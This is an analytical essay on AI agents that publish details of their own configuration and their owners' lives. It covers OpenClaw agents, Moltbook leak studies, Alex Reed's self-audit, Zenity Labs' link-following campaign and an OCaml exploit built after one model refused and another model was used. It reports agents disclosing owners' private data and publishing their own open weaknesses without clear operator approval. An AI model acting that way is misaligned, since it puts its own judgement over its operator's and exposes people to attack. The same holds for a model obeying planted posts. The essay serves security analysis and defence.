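OWASP, a foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, covers the problem in its Top 10 for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises against treating the system prompt as a secret, using it as a security control, or putting passwords and other sensitive data in it. The 2026 edition widened the category. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that it is now called "hidden context exposure" and covers any text hidden from users that an attacker can get the model to reveal. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*,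 the category ranks eighth in the new list, one place lower than before.

SecureFlag, a security training company, says the new category includes the system prompt, developer instructions, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. In an OpenClaw agent, the persona and memory files would surely count too. SecureFlag advises designers to assume that attackers can discover all of it, which is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to prompts. It treats exposure as a security matter when the text reveals secrets, the logic of a policy, tool definitions or other details that "materially increase attacker capability". This partly supports the objection, because a prompt without a password can still reveal the logic of a policy. The risk also grows with what the system can do. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 LLM Applications 2026 Realistic Security Model* observes that a manipulated model is much more dangerous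 when it can update records or trigger actions in other systems.

The usual argument is that publishing a prompt carries little risk if it follows OWASP's advice to hold no secrets and enforce no permissions. Rathbun's operator met that standard in one respect, because the file contains no password or address and the agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts. A reader therefore can't use the text to reach the operator's private data.

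Many operators don't follow the advice. Ember, an OpenClaw agent, commented on Shambaugh's second post with its owner's help. It wrote that it could edit its own persona file, which held its guardrails, including the requirement to ask before acting externally. Unless Ember's owner has set up an approval step in software, attackers can learn from the comment that the agent's main restraint is a line of text it can delete. The right remedy is to add the approval step, but until the owner does, the comment makes the agent less safe.

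### Where the usual reply fails

Some protections stop working when people know what sets them off, even if the operator builds them properly. Suppose the bookshop's agent checks orders for signs of fraud, such as a new customer buying several gift vouchers late at night. If the agent publishes the list of signs, a fraudster will avoid them by ordering one voucher in the afternoon. Moving the check from the prompt into software makes it an enforced guardrail, but the fraudster can still avoid it in the same way. The operator has to keep the list private and change it often, much like a key, but can still publish that the shop screens its orders.

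People can also set off a known trigger on purpose, and this seems to have happened in the Rathbun case. Shambaugh had been asking chatbots to research the attack on him, and their safety filters often cut the conversation short. Two readers of his third post thought Claude stopped because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If they were right, strangers had used a safeguard to keep Claude from helping Shambaugh.

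Other rules can't be enforced in software. For example, software can't reliably tell harsh criticism of a maintainer from defamation, so the operator has to rely on the model's judgement and the wording of its instructions. Anyone who had read Rathbun's file in January would have known that the agent would not back down and that it regarded nearly everything as fair game. That would have helped someone who wanted to provoke it into attacking a third person, but it would have helped Shambaugh just as much by showing him what kind of agent he was about to turn away. In either case, the operator could have prevented the attack by requiring a human to approve each post, but that would have sacrificed the autonomy that the experiment was meant to test.

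## Alex Reed: an agent that published an audit of its own weaknesses

Alex Reed, which describes itself as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, published an audit of its own setup in a post dated 28 April 2026. *I Audited My Own Agent Environment. Here's What I Found* (Reed, 2026) lists six problems, most of which were still open at the time. Reed explains that it did the audit "because nobody else was going to do it". It published without any incident like the one involving MJ Rathbun, whose operator released the agent's instructions after the damage was done.

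Outsiders can't confirm that an AI agent wrote the post or that the findings are true. The blog's front page reads like a human developer's profile, with an advertisement for Python and server work above a list of 26 posts, all dated between 24 and 30 April. *31 Sessions, $0 Revenue, and What I Learned About Building Software* describes an "AI-operated software studio" that had earned nothing and was struggling to be noticed, which would give a person or an agent a reason to publish something striking. In a post about declaring itself an AI, Reed called "AI-generated, human-unverified" an honest label, but the audit doesn't include it. The agent's logs would be the obvious evidence, but one of the six findings is that the agent can edit them.

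The audit also misdescribes an attack called Bissa Scanner. Reed writes that it "targeted OpenClaw directly" and gives this as one of its reasons for checking itself. According to The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026), the attacker used OpenClaw, along with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, to help break into more than 900 companies through a flaw in web software. Reed had described this correctly the day before in *I Run on OpenClaw* (2026). In that post, Reed also wrote that its commands go through approval steps and that it can't see the files of the machine's main user. The audit lists full command access, with no mention of approval, and the ability to read much of the machine. Either the setup changed between the two posts or one of the descriptions is wrong.

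### The six findings

Reed found that three of its keys allowed more than its work required. It narrowed the key for a search service. It left the key for a hosting service unchanged because, according to Reed, that service issues only all-or-nothing keys. The third key was for a disposable mail account, where Reed considered the risk low.

All of Reed's credentials were in unencrypted files that the agent could read. Reed moved them to a different folder and admitted that this was "security through obscurity, not real protection". But the post also names the folder, so its readers know where the credentials were moved.

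Nothing limited where Reed could send data, so it adopted rules such as not following arbitrary links and not running untrusted code. These rules work only if Reed follows them, and the main danger is that someone will persuade it to ignore its instructions. To address the problem of its editable logs, Reed added another log, which it can also edit.

The browser tool has a mode that uses the human user's logged-in browser session, which may include email and banking. Reed says it has never used this mode, and reports no change to it. Finally, background programs the agent starts can keep running after its session ends. Reed says it now tracks them and shuts them down, but this would not help if an attacker controlled the agent.

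All six weaknesses affect how much harm an attacker could do after gaining control of the agent, for instance through prompt injection, but none of them would give an attacker that control. The table sorts them by the kinds of detail introduced earlier.

| Finding | Kind of detail | At publication | Most such agents, or only this one? | Who could fix it | What publication adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
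| Keys with too much scope | Known gap | One narrowed, two open | The habit is common; the particular keys are Reed's | The operator; the hosting service for its own keys | Which accounts a stolen key would open |
| Credentials stored unprotected | Known gap and file layout | Open; files moved | Common, but the location is Reed's | The operator, with tools from the framework | The folder's name |
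| No limit on outgoing traffic | Known gap and guardrails | Open; rules in text only | Common | The operator | Confirmation that no software blocks the traffic |
| Logs the agent can edit | Known gap | Open | Common where the agent is not isolated | The operator or the framework's developers | A sign that an intrusion might go unnoticed |
| Access to the user's browser identity | General design and known gap | Open | A documented option; the operator's settings decide | The operator | Confirmation that the option is available here |
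| Processes that outlive a session | Known gap | Open; agent cleans up | Common | The operator or the framework's developers | Very little |

By Reed's account, then, the audit led to a single enforced improvement, the narrower search key.

### Weaknesses of a class and of one system

The table mixes two kinds of weakness that call for different treatment. A weakness of a class is shared by most systems of a type, such as OpenClaw agents keeping keys in readable files, while a weakness of one system is specific to a particular installation, such as which folder holds its keys. As a rough test, a weakness belongs to the class if the sentence describing it would be just as true and useful to other operators with another agent's name in it.

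Most of the weaknesses Reed found were already publicly known in agents of its kind. By 24 April, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had published a threat model of OpenClaw that described credentials stored without encryption. OpenClaw's security guidance warns that a browser profile with logged-in accounts gives the model access to them, and that scheduled jobs can keep running after the task that created them. The DFIR Report recommended narrowly scoped credentials and control over outgoing traffic six days before Reed did. Human operators have reported similar problems. ClawGear, in *I Audited My Own OpenClaw Deployment. It Scored 26/100*, describes finding search keys in a file meant for tracking costs.

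An attacker could therefore have guessed much of the audit, but confirmation is more useful than a guess, especially when an attack depends on several gaps at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of OpenClaw agents keep readable credentials, 70% have no limit on outgoing traffic and 70% can edit their own logs. If the three gaps were independent, about 34% of agents (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would have all of them. Reed's post, if accurate, raises that probability to 100% for one named agent. In practice, an operator who overlooks one gap is likely to overlook the others, so the starting figure would probably be above 34% and the attacker would gain less from the post.

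The details also accumulate from post to post. In *I Run on OpenClaw*, Reed gave the first name of a person whose files are on the same machine. The day after the audit, in *ClawSwarm and the Trust Problem Nobody Is Solving* (Reed, 2026), it described the instruction files it reads at the start of each session. That post responded to a report about 30 malicious skills that recruited OpenClaw agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Reed found none of them in its workspace, but added that no automated guard would have caught one. Because each post adds only a little, a reviewer who looked at them one at a time might well approve all three, but an attacker can read them together.

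In their guidance on what an installation announces to other devices on a local network, OpenClaw's developers warn that even supposedly harmless information, such as file paths, "helps attackers map your environment".

### Who should have heard first

The first private report of all six findings should have gone to Reed's operator, who could replace the keys, restrict the network, send logs to another machine and give the agent its own browser profile. Telling the operator would have been easy, since Reed lists sending messages to humans among its abilities. Reed mentions neither a private report nor the operator's approval to publish in the post, though either may have happened. The operator could also have checked some of the findings independently using OpenClaw's security check, which covers file permissions, browser exposure and similar settings.

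The framework's developers tell people to email them about vulnerabilities and warn, "Don't post publicly until fixed". This rule probably doesn't cover Reed's findings, since none of them involves the kind of bypass the developers require before they act on a report.

The developers have reason to be strict. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 marked critical, 95 were invalid. Steinberger makes fun of submissions that amount to "this dangerous opt-in mode is dangerous", which is close to what Reed wrote about the browser. He doesn't mention Reed, and there is no sign that any of OpenClaw's developers responded to the audit.

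Reed could therefore have publicly suggested automatic clean-up of background programs or tamper-proof logs right away, as ordinary improvements. But if the browser tool had opened the user's session after the operator had forbidden it, that would have been a bypass affecting every installation with the same setting, and Reed should have emailed the developers and kept quiet until they released a fix.

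The hosting service is the remaining candidate. If Reed is right, anyone who creates a key there can see that its access is all-or-nothing, so publicly asking for narrower keys reveals no secret. The harm comes from adding that a named agent holds such a key and keeps it in a readable file.

On this reasoning, Reed could have immediately published the request for narrower keys, its recommendations to agent platforms, and the story of the search key, since that gap was closed. It should have withheld the location of its credentials, the fact that only its own rules limited its traffic, and the state of its logs and browser access, at least until the operator had dealt with them.

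A 90-day deadline would make little sense for that second group. Vendors face deadlines because other people are running the flawed software and need either a fix or a warning. If Reed's operator ignores a private report, publishing the location of Reed's keys warns nobody who could use the warning, except people whose data the agent holds. They may deserve to know that their data is poorly protected, but the agent or its operator can tell them privately. If the operator does nothing, the agent can still ask again, for example, or decline work that needs the riskiest key.

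### A version without the target

A post that kept the lesson could have been much shorter:

> I recently checked what someone could do with my access if they took control of me. A key I used only for searching could also make changes, so I removed that permission. If you run an agent, these questions are worth an hour. Does each key allow only what the agent needs? Are the keys stored where the agent can't read them? Does the network limit where the agent can send data? Are its logs stored where it can't edit them? Does its browser use a separate profile with none of your accounts? Does everything it starts stop when it stops? If an answer depends on the agent obeying a rule, a setting that enforces the rule is safer. I gave my own answers to my operator, and I don't publish them.

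The last sentence matters because if the agent listed only the questions it could answer well, a reader could infer the gaps from what was missing. Declining to answer any of them avoids this. The search key is a safe exception because the story was about it and the gap no longer existed.

Two months earlier, Bub (2026), another self-described OpenClaw agent, took a different approach in *Report #001*. Bub said it had run every check in the report's security section on its own setup before writing. It reported that its software was up to date, that access required a login, and that it had never installed a skill from the public marketplace. It also said it had built defences against losing its safety instructions when a long conversation gets compressed, but didn't explain how they worked. Bub's human backer "reviewed for security before publication", a step that Reed doesn't mention. The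 report gives readers a useful list of things to check, but they can't tell whether Bub left out checks it had failed, so the report is poor evidence that Bub is secure.

Other agents have written about themselves without discussing their own unfixed weaknesses. *Technical Articles*, a series by an agent with more than 200 cycles of operation, covers the agent's memory, its hourly schedule and a bug that used up seven cycles in a row before the agent diagnosed it. An agent called Milo blogs about how agents trust skill files from outside, a weakness of agents in general. An agent may also have reported flaws privately. The security company AISLE's table of who reported flaws in OpenClaw includes an account named "aether-ai-agent", though a person could have chosen that name. The account is credited on four advisories, two of them rated high.

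### The case for the post as it stands

There is a reasonable defence of publishing the audit, since the gaps are common, the recommended fixes are standard, and many operators need to hear about them. Bub cites researchers who had found more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, at least 5,000 of them verifiably vulnerable. A first-person account of an ordinary setup may persuade operators who would never open a threat model, because an agent's admission that it fails most of the questions in the shorter version is harder to ignore than the questions alone.

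The most useful part of the audit may be its admission that nothing enforces some of the agent's rules. "The ones that are just rules are the ones that worry me," Reed writes. An operator who read only that the agent "does not follow arbitrary links" could have taken this for a technical restriction. Void's promise to check signatures shows how misleading a self-description can be when an agent doesn't say which of its rules are enforced.

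Criminals who work at scale also don't need to read an agent's blog. The Bissa attacker scanned millions of targets automatically and collected credentials from tens of thousands of configuration files. Nobody appears to have reported an attack on Reed. A copy of the blog's front page from 18 June listed no posts after 30 April, but a studio with no income could have stopped posting for many reasons.

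Still, a named agent with open gaps is a target for anyone who does read the blog, and attackers can act quickly on a published hint. Reed's lack of revenue offers less protection than one might expect, because a key for an AI service can be valuable to a thief even if its owner has no money. Such keys were the largest category in the Bissa haul. The same attacker tested stolen credentials and sorted victims by value, and a public list of an agent's accounts would make that work easier.

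The reply seems stronger to me than the defence because nearly all the benefit comes from the parts that apply to the whole class, and Reed could have published those alone. Knowing the name of a folder, for example, doesn't help other operators. The shorter version would lose the proof that a real agent had these gaps, but a survey could supply that more safely. If fifty operators answered the six questions and someone published only the totals, readers would learn how common each gap is without learning which operators had it.

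OpenClaw's later changes would have helped with some of this, though nothing connects them to Reed. Steinberger says the project has moved towards using references to secrets, which keeps the credentials themselves out of prompts, logs and the agent's stored state. By July, OpenClaw had also documented a policy setting that lets operators run their own check before any skill or plugin is installed. The defaults for sandboxing and command approval had not changed, so an agent repeating the audit that month could easily have found several of the same gaps.

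### Whether an agent can accept the risk for its operator

By publishing, Reed accepted a risk that fell mostly on other people. If someone used the post to take over the agent, the operator would lose the keys and pay for whatever the attacker did with them. The person logged in to the browser could lose much more. An employee who notices that the office's back door doesn't lock has no authority to announce it, even if they sincerely want other firms to check their doors. General permission to run a blog doesn't grant that authority to an employee or an agent.

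An operator can give explicit permission, as Cameron did when he chose to publish Void's code and instructions. The consent is then the operator's, and the agent only acts on it. But Reed's posts suggest that the machine's main user has separate files and accounts, and if that person isn't the operator, the operator can't accept the risk for them either. If a human secretly wrote the audit, the agent's permission is no longer at issue, but it still matters whether the main user accepted the risk.

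An operator who gives an agent a blog and never reads it seems responsible for whatever the agent publishes, since the operator chose that arrangement. But that doesn't mean the operator agreed to this particular disclosure. Most people who set up an agent to write about software would be surprised to find the location of their passwords in a post.

It is also unusually easy to manipulate an agent into agreeing. A stranger who wanted this information could suggest, in a comment or on a web page the agent was likely to read, that honest agents audit themselves in public. The suggestion needs no malicious code and sounds responsible, and the agent might sincerely conclude that publishing was its own idea. There is no evidence that this happened to Reed, but an operator who lets the agent decide which of its weaknesses to publish cannot rule it out. If human approval were required, someone who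 knows what the keys give access to would at least read the finished post before it was published.

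## What agents on Moltbook published about themselves and their owners

Void, MJ Rathbun and Alex Reed are three unusual agents, so they are poor evidence of how often agents reveal something important. Moltbook provides a far larger sample, though the measurement is rougher. It is a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. It opened in late January 2026, and by 29 March it reported 2,364,747 posts and more than 14 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026).

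An owner connects an OpenClaw agent to Moltbook by installing a skill. Zerhoudi and colleagues at the University of Passau explain that in early 2026 this skill told the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and work through it. The agent read the feed and might then comment or post. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people could use the same assistant on Moltbook that already handled their files and messages. Unless the owner kept the two jobs separate, the model could see private notes about the owner when it wrote a post.

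### Who wrote the posts

People wrote or directed many of these posts, though nobody knows how many. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who accessed Moltbook's database in the site's first week, found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* adds that a person could publish as an agent with a simple web request. The ratio is weaker evidence of human involvement than it seems, because most registered agents never posted. Luo and colleagues found only 20,894 that had posted by 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent.

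*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by a person. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person's prompting should make the intervals erratic. For each of 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced.

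The 54.8% is probably too high, since an agent that checks the site on schedule but posts only when it has something to write about will also look erratic. Li's best support comes from a 44-hour shutdown that logged every agent out. Erratic accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. But owners had to log their agents back in, so this may only show that those accounts had attentive owners, not that the owners dictated the posts.

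It is usually impossible to tell whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own or on its owner's instruction. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an owner could always have given a private instruction that would produce the same text. The paper allows a partial exception for an agent that reacts to news faster than a person could have typed an instruction. An attacker who finds a working password can use it either way, but the distinction matters for judging whether the owner meant to publish something.

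### The search for secrets

Zerhoudi and colleagues ran the largest search for secrets, covering 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments made between 27 January and 9 March 2026. They used regular expressions, patterns that match strings of a certain form, such as keys with one company's prefix and length. They counted both total and unique matches because agents often repeat themselves.

They then tested what they could. They sent some types of key to the services the keys belonged to and ran the standard checksum on card numbers. For IP addresses, which identify machines on a network, they checked whether a machine responded and looked up the internet provider and region.

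| Pattern | Unique matches | Total matches | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1,237 | 7,944 | Not determinable |
| IP address | 806 | 7,395 | 321 responded |
| Credit card number | 159 | 204 | 0 |
| Generic password | 55 | 67 | Not determinable |
| Generic API key | 12 | 13 | Not determinable |
| Login token (JWT) | 12 | 16 | Not determinable |
| GitHub token | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stripe key | 4 | 4 | 0 |
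| Amazon Web Services secret key | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Private key | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Google Cloud key | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The team did not confirm that any credential was live, but its tests were limited. Some keys were already several days old when tested, so their owners may have revoked them by then. The team couldn't test 79 of the 93 unique strings that looked like credentials, because these were login tokens, generic keys and passwords with too little context in the surrounding text. An attacker who read the rest of an agent's posts might have worked out what some of them opened. Still, 93 strings in about 8 million posts and comments is a low rate, at least for secrets in a form that pattern matching can recognise.

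The paper found 1,237 different email addresses; the 7,944 mentioned in its summary is the total number of matches. For IP addresses, the table gives 806 unique matches, but its footnote starts from 655, with no explanation of the difference. Of those 655, 538 were public addresses, and 321 of the 538 responded. A response proves only that there is a machine at that address. It may not be the agent's own, because some posts on Moltbook described attacks on specific addresses, and the count would include the targets.

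The same team found 12,470 unique Ethereum addresses, 3,529 of which had a transaction history. A cryptocurrency address is more like a bank account number than a password, since people have to share it to get paid. The risk is to privacy, because anyone can look up an address's transactions.

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, searched a smaller corpus, 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days, to mask personal data before releasing the corpus. They found 48 strings shaped like OpenAI keys, 140 that looked like passwords and 7 apparent seed phrases, which are lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. They did not test whether any of these pattern matches worked. They found about twice as many password matches as Zerhoudi and colleagues did in a far larger corpus that spans the same days, so both counts must depend heavily on how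 each team wrote its search patterns. The password pattern in *The Moltbook Files* catches whatever follows the word "password" and a separator, which could easily be an example or a joke.

### What the platform leaked

The largest exposure of credentials on Moltbook came from a misconfigured database, not from agents' posts. On 31 January, researchers at Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally safe to expose, but nobody had set the rules that limit what it can access. Anyone who found it could edit any post and read about 35,000 email addresses and the login tokens of all 1.5 million registered agents, including those that had never posted.

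Coordinated disclosure worked quickly in this case. Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC, and the last of several fixes was in place by 01:00, a little over three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so others may have found it too.

The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of them, agents shared keys for outside services, including OpenAI, in plain text. The agents and the platform share the blame, since the agents wrote the keys down and the platform left the messages exposed. An operator's instruction to keep keys out of public posts would not have prevented this.

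The flaw also makes posts from the first week harder to attribute. Until the fixes, an outsider could post as any agent or rewrite its existing posts, and it isn't known how often that happened.

### Posts about how agents are built

Agents on Moltbook often discussed their own construction. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) draws on 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. Researchers used software to group 4,943 posts that had more than 50 comments, and they estimate that roughly a quarter of the grouped material concerned agent infrastructure and functions. The seven groups they name in this category contain only 396 posts, or 8% of the sample. The estimate must therefore include other groups or count only the posts that the software could place in a group. The largest group, with 294 posts, was about how to keep memories from one session to the next.

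An agent can discuss memory without revealing anything about its own setup. No published study appears to count the Moltbook posts that reveal an agent's configuration, open ports or guardrails, so nobody can say how common posts like Reed's audit are. *Behind the Prompt* has the nearest figure. It used rough text patterns to flag 26.8% of 370,737 posts (about 99,000) as disclosing credentials, location or the operator's identity. Credentials can make up only a small fraction of those, given how few turned up in the larger corpus, and such simple patterns probably flag many harmless sentences.

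Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, picked out a post by an agent that had noticed 552 failed login attempts on its server and then realised that three of its data services were open to the internet. If they were still open when the agent posted, it had published a known gap in its own system, along with evidence that somebody was already trying to get in. In another post that Willison quoted, an agent said that it had full control of a phone from a remote server and that a private network kept the connection from being publicly exposed.

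Researchers could count such posts fairly easily, because the text is public and a language model can sort it. Luo and colleagues used that method to study instead the personal information that agents disclosed about their owners.

### What agents disclosed about their owners

The study covers 44,588 posts that 10,659 agents published between 27 January and 2 February. Each agent had a link to its owner's X account, and each owner had posted at least one tweet besides the one that registered the agent. Luo and colleagues used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to classify each post separately by whether it disclosed personal information about the owner and which of six categories that information fell into, with a confidence rating. They instructed the model to ignore what agents wrote about themselves and to answer no when unsure. They then removed any category that already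 appeared in the agent's public bio.

The researchers checked the results against human judgement. In a sample of 600 flagged posts, 12.0% of the high-confidence flags were wrong, as were 41.1% of the medium-confidence ones. Of 361 posts that the model had passed as clean, six (1.7%) contained disclosures. The researchers kept only the high-confidence flags, which left 6,220 posts (14.0% of the total) from 3,685 agents (34.6% of those in the study). The 14.0% figure is cautious, since about 18% of posts disclosed something if the error rates from the samples hold for all the posts.

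| Information about the owner | Posts | Share of disclosing posts | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 4,699 | 75.5% | 27.3% |
| Location | 1,689 | 27.2% | 12.1% |
| Family and relationships | 800 | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Finances | 756 | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| Habits and routines | 644 | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| Health | 151 | 2.4% | 1.0% |

One post can fall into several categories. Most disclosures were about work, such as an owner developing Android apps. Rarer disclosures, including illnesses, seized bank accounts and complaints about a partner, could do real harm. Ordinary details can also reveal a lot when combined. One agent described the report it sends its owner at a fixed time each morning, which revealed that he has children, roughly where he lives and which app he sells. Those details are probably enough to identify him.

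The disclosures accumulated quickly. Among agents with at least five posts, 47.9% had disclosed something, after less than a week on the platform.

Personal details like these are useful for reconnaissance, for example to someone who wants to pose as the owner's colleague. They also fail Kerckhoffs's test that a secret should be easy to change, because an owner can't change a diagnosis or who their children are. Deleting the post may not help, because some of the public datasets that Brach and colleagues list contain unaltered copies of Moltbook posts.

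The human checks did not establish whether the details were true. Models can produce false details, and an agent that writes about "my human" may be making up a character to suit the forum. A false story about an owner's debts could still embarrass the owner, but it would be less useful to an attacker.

### Whether the owners meant to share it

Luo and colleagues exclude anything in the agent's public bio in order to count only unintended leaks. But they also report that the agent writes this bio itself when it registers, so a detail's absence from the bio doesn't show that the owner wanted to keep it private.

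A second model classed 36.9% of the disclosing posts as negative in tone and 10.5% as mocking, and few owners would tell their agents to mock them. But it classed only 1.2% as neutral, which is hard to believe of posts that mostly mention somebody's job, so its other tone labels may not be reliable.

Three cases the researchers examined closely are more persuasive. Each owner had posted fewer than ten tweets, so the researchers could read them all. None of the tweets mentioned the troubles the agents described, which included court actions, a child's medical condition and mental health treatment. It would be strange for an owner to ask an agent to publish such things. Still, the researchers acknowledge that the owners may have supplied the information in private instructions, or that the agents may have invented it.

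Finally, the researchers compared each agent's posts with its owner's tweets on 43 features, such as topics, sentiment and use of capital letters. Agents that wrote more like their owners were slightly more likely to disclose something, by 1.32 percentage points for each standard deviation of similarity. Agents may have absorbed their owners' habits and private details together in everyday use, or some owners may have written the posts themselves. The link held when the researchers excluded up to 2,142 accounts with suspicious timing, or 20.1% of the sample. However, Li classed more than half of the accounts in a similar population as human-influenced, and for most of the week in question anyone could have posted as any agent.

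The most painful disclosures seem more likely to have come from an agent's indiscretion than from an owner's instructions. But the 34.6% is the share of agents that disclosed something, and nobody asked their owners whether they minded.

### Whether other agents noticed

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that leaks on Moltbook persist because no agent flags them, downvotes them or enforces any norm against them. They inferred this from how agents behaved across the whole platform, not from the replies to particular leaks. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received even one downvote. On a human forum, somebody would probably warn a user who had just posted a password.

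Agents sometimes warned one another about other dangers. According to *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies urging caution, although *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes such pushback as inconsistent. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post from 30 January about another agent's scan of 286 skills, which found one that posed as a weather tool and stole credentials. The author of the post proposed that developers sign their skills and declare what each one needs to access. The post described a weakness of skills in general, without helping anyone break into the author's own machine. In the sample that 10a Labs grouped by topic, posts on this subject averaged about 1,540 comments, roughly twice as many as posts on memory.

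Those warnings help agents that might otherwise follow a dangerous instruction. A public warning to an agent that had leaked something would often have gone unread, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. It would also have pointed out the leak to other readers. A private message to the owner would have worked better. About 85% of the agents that had posted by 2 February had a public link to their owner's X account, so anyone who spotted a live key could have tried to contact the person able to replace it.

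## The Zenity campaign and the OCaml and PHP leaks: what attackers gain from a description

In the cases so far, no one has traced an attack to something an agent published about itself. Three events from 2026 give indirect evidence of what an attacker could do with such a post. The security company Zenity studied how Moltbook worked, then got agents on the platform to visit its website. A maintainer of the programming language OCaml found that a rough description of a flaw was enough for his own AI agents to find it. News of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, leaked a day before the fix.

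### How a description helps an attacker

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI systems. Both list reconnaissance as a separate stage of an attack. ATT&CK's categories include gathering information about a target's machines, network, people and organisation, and both catalogues include searching the target's own websites. An agent's blog is one of those websites, and a single post can reveal information in several of these categories. The bookshop's agent could name its server software, its mail provider and the person who looks after the shop's computer in one paragraph.

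An attacker who reads that paragraph can decide whether the shop is worth attacking, be surer that a particular attack will work, and spend less time preparing it. How much this helps depends on what the attacker could have found out anyway. Suppose 5% of agents will run any command without approval, and an attacker checks agents one at a time. Finding one takes 20 checks on average (1 ÷ 0.05). At ten minutes a check, the search takes over three hours, and a post revealing that an agent has this gap cuts it to one ten-minute check. If the attacker's own AI agent does each check in a second, the same post saves 19 seconds.

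So automation makes the time saved by a description matter less, but only for facts that an attacker can check from outside. An attacker can't tell by probing an agent whether its owner ever reads the logs, and some probes would alert the owner. A post that reveals such facts is as useful to an attacker as it was before automation.

### Zenity Labs' campaign on Moltbook

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes an early 2026 experiment by researchers at a company that sells security for AI agents. They wanted to know how many agents were really active on Moltbook, where they were, and whether an outsider could direct them through posts alone.

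The researchers published posts that encouraged agents to open a harmless link, which led to a page that recorded each visitor's network address. In less than a week, the page received about 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 addresses in over 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses, followed by Germany with 72.

These figures are only a rough count of agents, because one address can serve several agents and an agent can change its address. People who read Moltbook could also have opened the link, although the researchers attribute every visit to an agent. Their conclusion refers to "hundreds" of active agents, which is more cautious than the figure in their results. An address may also belong to a rented server, in which case it can be traced to a data centre but is little help in finding where the owner lives.

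Opening a link is also much less serious than handing over a password. The researchers write that a malicious actor could have used far more harmful instructions. This is plausible, because whoever controls a page can put a prompt injection on it, but the campaign did not test whether the agents would have obeyed one. In rehearsals, the researchers' own agents largely ignored posts that relied on simple prompt injection.

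The researchers learned from each visit alone that a machine at a certain address was probably running an agent that read strangers' posts and followed their links. A list of these machines would be useful to an attacker for reconnaissance, and the researchers compiled it without any agent having to publish anything about itself.

In the rehearsals, posts about agents' configuration, schedules and skills attracted particular interest. The researchers think this is because the same terms already appear in the text that agents work from, but they did not test that explanation. When an agent writes about how it is built, its post may attract other agents as well as human readers, and an attacker who replies to the post could reach them too. The text can also spread further than its author intends. During the campaign, other agents began publishing their own variations of the researchers' posts.

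### What an agent's own post adds

The researchers planned the campaign using the skill and the checklist, which Moltbook had published, so they would have learned nothing new from a post about how often an agent checked the site.

An attacker who reads an agent's own post therefore learns mainly how its setup differs from the defaults. Confirmation of a default can also be useful when many operators change it, as with the optional protections that Alex Reed's audit showed to be missing. The researchers could not learn from public files which models the other agents were using, so they rehearsed on several that seemed popular. An agent that names its model probably makes it a little easier for an attacker to choose what to rehearse on.

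An operator can estimate what a sentence adds by asking whether a stranger could look the fact up, and if not, whether the stranger could discover it by testing without anyone noticing. These are some further sentences from the bookshop's blog:

| Sentence | How else an attacker could find out | What the post adds |
|---|---|---|
| "I look at Moltbook every half hour." | The platform's public files | Almost nothing |
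| "I am still on last spring's version of OpenClaw." | Testing, which might fail or be noticeable | Which published flaws may still work |
| "Orders over £500 wait until my owner has looked at them." | Placing several orders | The amount to stay below |
| "My owner reads my logs on Sundays." | Probably no way at all | Six days on which nobody is looking |

The last sentence contains no password, address or technical term, but it may well be the most useful of the four to any burglar.

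The second sentence, which gives the version number, goes out of date as soon as the owner updates the software, while the fourth, about the logs, could stay true for years. An operator who has already published all four sentences can update the software in an afternoon, but would have to change a habit to fix the problem with the logs.

### A rough hint about an OCaml library

Defenders have traditionally relied on a delay between the first news of a flaw and the first attack. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, explains that the delay existed because someone had to find the relevant code change, work out the original mistake and build an attack, which took experience and hours of reading. With a language model, each further attempt takes almost no effort.

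*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, August 2026) describes how short that delay had become. It recounts what happened after Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, received a private report of a flaw in an OCaml web library. Somebody had found the flaw with Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

Before examining the fix in detail, Madhavapeddy pointed his own agent at the affected code and told it only what general type of problem to look for. Claude Fable refused because of its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, accepted the task and found several related flaws. His agent then produced a working attack on a test server in less than a minute.

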